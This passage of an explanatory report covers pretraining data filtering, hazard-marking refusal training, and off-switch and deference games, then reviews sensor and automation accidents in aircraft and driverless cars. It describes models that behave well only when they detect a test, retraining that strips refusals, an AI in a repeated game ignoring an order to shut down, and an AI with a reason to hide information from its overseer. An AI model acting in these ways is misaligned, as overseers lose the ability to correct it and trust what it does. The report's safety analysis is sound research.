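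A smaller experiment suggests why steering worked better on this model. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions to put them in, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j ≠ i

Here v_i is the unit vector in the direction of feature i. If toxicity is highly entangled with a harmless topic, steering the model away from toxicity also damages its handling of that topic. In a tiny model that represented 12 patterns in four dimensions, the patterns that were rare in training were the most entangled, and they became less entangled as the researchers added more examples.

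The benefit has limits. Toxicity under steering was lowest when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training data, and it rose again beyond that. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. On a second toxicity test, weak steering brought the 4chan model down to 20.1, but medium steering brought the clean model down to 20.4 with only slightly more damage to its predictions. The advantage also depended on how the models were then trained. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the model with 10% 4chan posts scored 27.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. After training on example answers alone, the scores were much closer, at 37.6 and 39.3.

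### More precise refusals

Although toxicity is a matter of style as much as content, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that a model needs the same familiarity with dangerous science as with toxic text, because hazardous and harmless biology share so much vocabulary. A model that can't distinguish them well has to refuse both or answer both.

One method puts a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training text. The model then learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them otherwise. The company running the model never supplies the marker to the public, and users who typed it themselves still got refusals.

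They compared this with ordinary refusal training, which used the same refusals but left out the hazardous answers. The hazardous questions came from WMDP-Bio, a test of biology knowledge that serves as a relatively safe stand-in for knowledge about weapons. In the version where models wrote their own answers, the results were:

| Training | Hazardous questions refused | Ordinary virology questions refused | Hazardous questions that drew usable detail |
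|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 94.7% | 48.2% | 3.5% |
| Refusals and marked answers | 87.9% | 30.1% | 6.9% |

The model that had learned the answers was more selective, but it also revealed usable detail about twice as often. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm that detail could do compared with the value of the extra virology answers.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues varied the share of marked answers that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more accurate hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively (a rank correlation of 0.54). This is evidence that knowledge helps, but the experiment only compared models taught more wrong answers with models taught fewer. A model that had never studied the subject might behave differently.

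*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) notes that a model may answer a request while still representing it as harmful, so recognising harm doesn't ensure refusal either. The marker method assumes that attackers can't get the model's parameters. Anyone who can download and retrain a model may be able to remove its refusals and recover the hazardous knowledge it still contains.

### Leaving the knowledge out

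O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to solve this problem by filtering biology related to weapons out of pretraining. Their filter has two stages:

1. A keyword search flags any document with at least two terms from a list, which another AI model compiled from 24,453 papers on hazardous subjects. About 8% of the pretraining documents were flagged.
2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and removes those that seem hazardous.

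The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the keyword search flagged. The full filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate what a model knows. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and also used a version that scored each possible answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general abilities showed no measurable loss.

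The filtered models also resisted retraining on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, *circuit breaking*, disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not undo the effect of filtering.

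This is still a modest barrier for a determined attacker, since the retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP tests and documents cost more than $200,000 to create, and material on real weapons could be harder to assemble. But an attacker who already had suitable documents would avoid that cost.

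Like detectors, filters miss some of their targets and flag material they shouldn't. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of its target documents but discarded over 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it removed was on target. *DETER* (2026) explores using hazardous text instead of discarding it. During pretraining, developers periodically use the text for updates that suppress the model's knowledge of the subject, aiming to make later retraining harder.

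Some developers of biology models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

### When the model can look things up

A model that never learned a fact can still use it after reading it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of the two withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the summary.

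Giving a filtered model a search tool could therefore undo much of the filter's benefit. The researchers point out that someone with such a tool could find the information without the model's help. That is a good reply when the danger is a single fact, but a weaker one when the danger comes from combining many sources, which a capable model might do better than the person asking.

Companies that keep their models' parameters private could make use of this weakness. They could train a model without the hazardous knowledge and let only trusted users connect it to a database that contains that knowledge. A vaccine researcher would then find the same model more useful than an anonymous user would.

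### Refusing an unfamiliar subject

If a model needs to understand a hazard to refuse it, filtering the hazard out of its training data should make its refusals worse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that whether this happens depends on how the data is filtered. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. One filter removed whole documents, while another replaced only the medical tokens with a blank.

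Removing tokens was far more effective than removing whole documents. A model trained on unfiltered text could match the medical performance of the largest token-filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and that of the largest document-filtered model with about 1/30. Undoing the token filter also took 13 times as much retraining text as undoing a leading method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining.

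The researchers then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which would let it recognise a medical question without knowing any medicine. Probe results support this explanation. Probes on filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text almost as well as probes on unfiltered models, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

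This result doesn't necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes refusals more selective, because the two tests required different distinctions. Rathi and Radford's models had to tell health questions from general ones, and unfamiliarity is a good clue that a question is about health. Lee and colleagues' models had to tell hazardous biology from ordinary virology, and a model unfamiliar with both would have little to go on. A model may be able to refuse a whole subject it knows little about, but it needs knowledge of that subject to answer the harmless questions within it.

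### Should an AI understand people?

Some knowledge is dangerous because it is useful for almost everything an AI does. For example, an AI that understands people can work out both what they want and how to manipulate them. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that researchers should put more effort into AI systems that don't model people's preferences or thinking.

Kumar and Garrabrant's first argument is about checking an AI's work. Suppose a system designs a transport network for a new city, and human reviewers judge the design. If the system has learned only about transport, a design that impresses the reviewers is probably good. Their approval is weaker evidence if the system has also learned what impresses reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject.

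An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 20 of every 100 designs are good, and reviewers approve 18 of those 20. If they also approve 8 of the 80 bad designs, then 69% of the approved designs are good. If the system has learned to make bad designs look better, and the same reviewers approve 48 of the 80 bad designs, the figure falls to 27%.

Their second argument is about bugs. They describe modelling people as "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small error could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. Accidentally reversing a system's goal would probably be worse if the goal concerned human preferences than if it concerned solving puzzles.

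Kumar and Garrabrant also set out several replies. Explicit instructions usually leave out things people care about, and a system without a model of people can't work out what those things are. Information about people is also hard to keep out of a system, since a transport network is built for people and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. Modelling people may be the best way to do some jobs. People may also need to supervise how an AI reasons, and an AI trained under that supervision is likely to learn about its supervisors.

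These replies are convincing for a general assistant, which is of little use if it can't understand what its user means. The original argument is stronger for specialised systems, such as one that only proves theorems. It also comes too late for today's language models, which have already learned from text that people wrote. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves expected training on such text to produce models of people more readily than training in a computer-generated world.

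Developers could still leave out narrower kinds of knowledge about people, such as how they test AI systems. A model that can recognise tests may restrain itself only during them. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out text about evaluations and monitoring. They expect their results to carry over to this kind of filtering, but didn't test it.

### Knowing and noticing

Filtering seems to work for dangerous biology but not for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because the first depends on knowledge and the second on *propensities*, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. Knowledge of how to modify a virus consists of precise facts from a small share of documents, so removing those documents can remove the knowledge. A model needs no such facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. When the researchers tested another team's models, which were trained on text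 filtered for harmful content in general, those models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones.

This is a hypothesis, but it fits most of the evidence. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) similarly argues that a model can combine and generalise from entirely safe text in ways that lead to unsafe behaviour. It proposes adding regular reflections about safety to the pretraining text, so that the model learns to notice problems in addition to seeing fewer bad examples.

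Some requests involve both kinds of danger. Suppose someone asks a series of chemistry questions that each look harmless but together lead to a weapon. A model that was never trained on information about the weapon can't supply the crucial step, but it may help with all the others because it can't recognise where they lead. A model that was trained on that information could detect the pattern and stop, provided that it was also trained to refuse in such cases and nobody has removed the refusals. Filtering is therefore more attractive for models that anyone can download and retrain, and recognition for models whose developers keep control of them.

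The danger for an agent often comes from its surroundings rather than its training. A coding agent that can't recognise a password might publish one while sharing a user's files. Filtering its training data wouldn't prevent this, because the password is in those files and the agent has to notice it.

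## Does an AI that sees more defer more to people?

Seeing more may make an AI defer to people either more or less often, even if it has the same goals as they do. To *defer* is to leave a decision to a human instead of acting at once. A guard can force an agent to defer, as when Claude Code goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. An AI might also defer without a guard, because it expects a better result if a person decides. That choice depends on what the AI and the person can each observe.

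### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with a plan and a person who can switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the switch, or switch itself off, or tell the person about the plan and wait for them to either allow it or switch the robot off.

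Let U be the plan's value to the person, with switching off worth 0. A rational person allows the plan only if U is positive, so

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do by itself. Suppose it thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0, but waiting is worth 5, because the person stops the plan whenever it would do harm. The person's decision works like a sensor reading of their preferences, and as in Blackwell's theorem, a free reading can't make the robot's best result worse. If the robot is already certain about the plan, waiting and deciding alone are worth the same.

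This changes if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact threshold for this model. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it does best to wait as long as

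|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

where a higher β means a more error-prone person. For example, with β = 1, a robot that expects its plan to be worth 1 waits if σ is 2, because the threshold is then 2. If it learns enough about the person to reduce σ to 1, and still expects the plan to be worth 1, the threshold falls to 0.5 and it acts without waiting.

Learning more about an error-prone person can therefore make the robot defer less. Its designers could keep it unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful to the person.

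### The file-deletion game

In the original game, the person knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets each side see something the other doesn't. The AI and the person still share goals, and the person is still rational.

In their main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The AI gets some code from another program. The code is either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code scores 0, and running it scores:

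| Version (seen by the person) | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The worst result, −5, occurs when modern code crashes a computer running version 1.0. Legacy code on version 2.0 only fails to delete the files.

Suppose the AI always waits, so the person can't tell which code the AI has. On version 1.0, running the code would score −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it would score +2 on average, so the person approves. The average over all four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

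The AI can do better by running legacy code immediately and waiting only when it has modern code. Legacy code then scores +3 or −1. With modern code, the person correctly refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. Even an AI that fully shares a rational person's goals can therefore have a reason not to wait.

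Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI sees nothing relevant beyond what the person sees, it can always defer without lowering the best achievable score. If it sees everything relevant that the person sees, it never needs to defer. Both results hold even when neither side knows the whole situation.

Giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less.

### A better-informed person

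In a variant of the game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely, and the AI still sees only the code.

| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the person sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. Their best policy is to refuse if it starts with 1 and approve if it starts with 2, and the AI's best policy is to wait with both types of code. The average score is then (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

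If the person can now see the full version number, approving on version 1.1 becomes worthwhile, because the gain of 3 from code B outweighs the loss of 2 from code A. But they still can't see the code, so if the AI asked about code A, they would refuse on version 1.0, where it works, and approve on version 1.1, where it doesn't. The AI therefore runs code A without asking and defers only with code B. The average rises to 4/3, and the AI defers half the time instead of always.

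Part of this improvement doesn't require the AI to defer less. If the designers made the AI wait every time, the average would still rise from 1 to 7/6 because the person has a better view of the version number.

### A better-informed AI

In an example from the paper's appendix, an AI defers more after its perception improves. An assistant can try to fix all the bugs in someone's code, but it sometimes introduces new ones. The person is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and the code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. The person knows their own skill level but not the number of bugs.

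| Person | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

At first, the assistant can tell only whether the code has more than a few bugs. If it does, the assistant's best choice is to start fixing them at once, which is a mistake only when the user is an expert and the code has some bugs rather than many. If there are few bugs, the assistant waits for approval, which novices give and experts refuse.

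An upgrade then lets the assistant distinguish "some" bugs from "many". It still acts at once when there are many, since this helps everyone, but it now waits when there are some, so that experts can refuse. It therefore defers in two-thirds of cases, up from one-third.

Garber and colleagues work out these two cases. The same payoffs also show what would happen if the assistant saw less than this, or more:

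| What the assistant sees | When it waits | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always | 3/2 |
| Whether there are more than a few bugs | Few bugs | 5/3 |
| Few, some or many bugs | Few or some bugs | 11/6 |
| The number of bugs and the person's skill | Never needs to | 11/6 |

As the assistant's perception improves, its deference falls, rises and falls again, although its score never falls.

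This happens because new information lets the AI and the person pick out sets of situations that they couldn't pick out before. In the version-number example, the best set is every situation except the one that scores −5. They can act in exactly that set only once the person sees the full version number, and doing so requires the AI to wait less. In the bug-fixing example, the best set leaves out experts with few or some bugs, and acting only in that set requires the AI to wait more.

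Garber and colleagues prove by example that better perception can either increase or decrease an AI's deference to people. They leave open how often each happens in practice.

### Is it bad for an AI not to wait?

In these games, when an AI acts without waiting, it does so because this gives the person a better result on average. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoffs may not capture everything the person cares about. If crashing the computer would also destroy a week's work that the payoffs leave out, the best policy in the game could be a bad one in reality.

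The games also use a single move, "act without waiting", for both an assistant that deletes files without asking and a robot that disables its off switch. But the assistant might still stop as soon as someone told it to. The file-deletion result is therefore a good reason to expect AIs to sometimes act without asking, but weaker evidence that they would resist an order to shut down.

### What waiting tells the person

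If the AI waits only when it has modern code, the person can infer from its waiting that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication. A real person might not draw the inference, and Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand typically think only one or two steps ahead.

In the examples so far, this would make no difference, because the person's best decisions are the same either way. But Garber and colleagues give another example in which someone who ignores the message does worse with better information. The AI sees whether a plan is type A or B, and the person sees something about which of three equally likely situations they are in:

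| Situation | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose the person can recognise situation 3 but can't distinguish the other two. They refuse in situation 3 and otherwise approve, since plans in situations 1 and 2 score +1/4 on average. The AI can then ask about plan A and switch itself off with plan B, for an average of 1/2.

If the person can distinguish all three situations, they also refuse in situation 2, where the two plans average −1/2. They don't consider that the AI could ask only about plan A, which would be worth approving. The AI's best response is to ask about both plans, and the average falls to 1/3. An AI that controlled what this person saw would therefore have a reason to hide the difference between situations 1 and 2. Schelling's blackmail victims also lose by being better informed, but an opponent causes their loss, whereas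 here the person and the AI want the same thing.

### When asking takes effort

In all of these games, asking for a person's attention has no downside. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a hypothetical household robot that, before picking up each mug, asks whether it should shut off. It would rarely do anything unwanted but would be too annoying to use. (A *corrigible* AI lets people correct it or shut it down. CIRL is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI learns what a person wants by interacting with them.) If questions burden the person, an AI that maximises the person's payoff will skip those whose answers are unlikely to help enough to justify the interruption.

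*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines this cost with private information on both sides. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. To an operator who cares about safety, the move is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so the move looks worth +49 on average.

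If the robot asked and the operator treated the question as routine, she would tell it to go ahead. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall. The robot's better perception doesn't improve safety here because the operator wouldn't take the question as a warning.

The result changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer the danger from the question, and stops the robot. The robot can't be sure that this operator values safety over speed, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that they do is more than about 12%. Tong suggests designing the interface so that questions are credible, or rare enough to be informative. Claude Code's users, who approve nearly all requests, presumably learn little from being asked.

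The operator might also learn over time. In Tong's model, she becomes more suspicious after seeing dropped loads, and a question she ignores can make her more willing to intervene later. However, the robot in this model can only go ahead or ask. If it could also decline the job, as the AIs in Garber and colleagues' games can, it could avoid the accident without the operator's help.

### More than one decision

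In the original game, an AI that shuts down gives up only one plan. Freedman and Gleave extend the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 to the person and the other +1. The AI proposes the first action, and the person tells it to shut down. The AI correctly concludes that the action is bad. But 99 rounds remain and the other action might be good, so the AI ignores the order and proposes it next.

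They find a simple remedy, which is to let the person also answer "wait", meaning "don't do that, but stay on". The AI can then infer from an order to shut off that the person expects nothing better from it, so it has no reason to stay on. Even without this option, the AI doesn't carry out the action that the person rejected, so its disobedience is fairly mild.

AIs that would each defer alone can also fail to defer when they act together. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each run an advertising campaign, and one manager who can stop both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. When σ and β are both 1, the threshold for waiting is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other switched itself off.

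If both agents' campaigns run, they share one budget. An agent that waits risks letting the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Each agent therefore launches its own campaign immediately, even though they have the same goal and differ only in their beliefs. This problem disappears when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. In that case, agents that would defer alone also defer together.

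### Mistaken goals

The assumption of shared goals is probably the hardest to satisfy. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that an AI should accept correction even if its code has errors. According to *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Carey shows that the off-switch results depend on the AI having no such errors.

Freedman and Gleave give the example of an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. If the person asks for chocolate, the AI might conclude that they are reluctant to admit to such plain tastes. More observations could make the problem worse, because an AI that misinterprets them may become more certain without becoming more accurate. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not value learning at all, or might doubt that the person's decision would reveal their true preferences.

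Designers can avoid relying on the AI's uncertainty by making deference a goal in itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this in a version of Garber and colleagues' game by ranking deference and honesty above success at the task. In the file-deletion game, an AI that always put deference first would wait no matter which code it saw. If it couldn't tell the person anything about the code, the average score would be 1 instead of 7/4.

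If the AI could also tell the person which code it had, the person would run only compatible code, and the average would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can report everything it sees can always defer without lowering the best achievable score, but partial reports don't guarantee this. Garber and colleagues also show that allowing an AI one more possible message can make it defer less, because it may use its few messages where the person's judgement is most valuable and act alone everywhere else.

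## What can undo the safety that a new sensor adds?

A new sensor may leave people no safer if it makes mistakes, if the system responds badly to a correct reading, or if people use the system more because they trust it. The effect of mistakes is the easiest of these to calculate, and it depends on what the system did before the sensor was added.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose the corridor robot gets a better detector than the realistic one described earlier, so that it misses only 5% of people. The robot goes fast whenever the detector reads "clear". A person is present on 10% of trips, so the robot passes someone at speed on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of its trips, or one in 200. If each of these passes counts as one unit of harm, the detector has this effect:

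| Robot's behaviour before | Harm per trip before | Harm per trip with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Always slow | 0 | 0.005 |

The same detector removes 95% of the harm in one corridor and causes all of the harm in the other. In cases between these two, the robot used to go fast on a share f of its trips, whether or not anyone was there, so the harm was 0.10f per trip. The detector makes such a corridor safer only if f was more than 5%, the detector's miss rate.

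False alarms do no harm here, because a robot on wheels that slows down for nobody only arrives late. But some machines respond to danger in ways that can injure people. A fuller estimate is

harm per trip = p m L + (1 − p) a K

where p is the chance that a danger is present, m is the miss rate and a is the false alarm rate. L is the harm from failing to respond to a real danger, and K is the harm from responding to one that isn't there. In the corridor, K is zero.

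When dangers are rare, even a very accurate sensor can produce mostly false alarms. If a danger arises on one trip in a million and the sensor raises a false alarm on one trip in 100,000, false alarms will outnumber real ones by about ten to one. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on K.

The formula also assumes that a system responds correctly and in time when it detects a danger, which several driverless cars have failed to do.

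### False readings that moved aircraft

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too steep, the wings lose lift, and the right response is to lower the nose. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that did this automatically. In October 2018, false sensor readings repeatedly set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

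Indonesian investigators listed MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor among nine factors that contributed to the crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The pilots were supposed to be the backup. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a problem within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer and didn't understand what was happening. Boeing also hadn't examined the effects of repeated false MCAS activations.

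More sensors make this kind of accident less likely, but they don't rule it out. The Airbus A330 on Qantas Flight 72 had three units measuring its angle of attack. On 7 October 2008, while it was cruising at 37,000 feet, one of them began to send out brief false values, or spikes. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, describes how the flight computers normally dealt with a spike:

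1. They compared the three values. If all three agreed, they used the average of the first two.
2. If the first or second value was far from the others, they ignored the current readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

This worked well for a single spike, but the computers couldn't handle several spikes from the same unit 1.2 seconds apart. The computers pushed the nose down for less than two seconds, which was enough to throw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

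The two other units worked normally throughout the flight, so the aircraft had the information it needed to reject the false values. The fault was in how its computers combined the readings. The ATSB knows of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. The manufacturer has since redesigned the software.

If the faulty unit had been connected only to the cockpit displays, the pilots would still have had to deal with a stream of false warnings, but the aircraft wouldn't have dived. A light curtain wired to start a power press carries the same kind of risk, since a false reading can start the press.

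### A car that recognised the danger and didn't brake

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

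Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber's self-driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but couldn't predict her path because it kept changing its classification of her. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

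Even then, the car didn't brake, because Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression", which held back any planned braking for one second so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent manoeuvres. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the car could still have reduced the force of the impact by braking at once. The human operator was meant to take over during that second, but police concluded that she was watching a television programme. She began to brake after the car hit Herzberg.

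The Volvo also came with its manufacturer's automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled this whenever its own system was driving, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", Fortune (2018) reports. Nobody can be sure that the manufacturer's system would have saved Herzberg. But Uber had disabled a safety system as well as adding sensors, so its car could have been less safe than an ordinary Volvo.

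Both decisions were meant to reduce false alarms, but they also made the car more likely to fail to respond to a real danger. A one-second delay does little harm if the system recognises a danger five seconds ahead, but with only 1.2 seconds left, it has almost the same effect as not detecting the danger at all.

### Floods, school buses and roadworks

Waymo's driverless taxis have had several failures of this kind more recently. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator.

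The car had already detected the water, so better water detection wouldn't have solved the problem. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood.

An earlier recall, of 3,067 vehicles, concerned cars that did stop but drove on too soon. Waymo's cars must stay stopped while a school bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, but they also have a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The new predictions had triggered the existing rule against blocking buses at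 the wrong time.

Waymo finished updating the software in November 2025, but the violations continued. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a remote human assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The car deferred to a person when it was unsure, as many designers would want, but the person made the mistake. In November 2026, Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the regulator was investigating whether the update had failed, since most of the violations came after it.

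Avoiding one danger can also lead a car into another. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software and returned to the freeways in late June. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways nationwide.

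The second recall that Rivers describes concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying an officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. An order can still be in force when a car's sensors can no longer detect the signal, so the car also needs a rule for what to do then.

These recalls show that good perception doesn't guarantee a good response, even in a fleet with a strong overall safety record. But they don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus failures that led to its recall or from the closed-lane incidents in November's filing. In Austin, five other vehicles passed the same school bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting.

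### A fallback that caused the injury

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that it then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises a technical investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop instead of pulling over.

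Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, because a car standing in traffic may cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is underneath, and the car had no reliable information about this. A cautious guard would have kept the car where it was, since blocking traffic is a much smaller harm than driving over a person.

### Taking control at the last moment

Designers have to weigh the danger of letting a sensor move a machine against the danger of doing nothing. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. Like MCAS, it can override the pilot, but its designers made it much harder to trigger by mistake.

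One of Auto GCAS's design rules is that it must not impede the pilot. Air Combat Command explains that it should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Fighter pilots often dive or fly low on purpose, so a system that intervened early would interrupt them constantly, and they might switch it off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until there is almost no time left. In its first save, it pulled an F-16 out of a steep attack on a ground target "at the very last possible second", according to an Air Force programme manager quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

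Uber's system also waited, but always for one second, however little time remained. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment when pulling up will still work. Waiting also gives it better evidence that a dive is unintended, because a pilot who is diving on purpose will usually have pulled up by then.

Auto GCAS is especially useful when the pilot can't respond. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration and survived because the system flew the recovery. A conscious pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

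Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Together, the two percentages imply that the system could prevent about 74% of F-16 deaths.

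The record of saves comes from the aircraft's manufacturer and the Air Force. Counting a save means judging what would otherwise have happened, which is fairly easy when an unconscious pilot is heading for the ground. A full assessment would also need the number of unnecessary activations and any harm the system did, which these sources don't give. Still, the saves are good evidence that a safety system with the power to move a machine can be worth having.

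### When should a guard only be able to block?

The accidents differ in what a better guard would have had to do:

| Case | What the machine should have done | Would a guard that can only block have been enough? |
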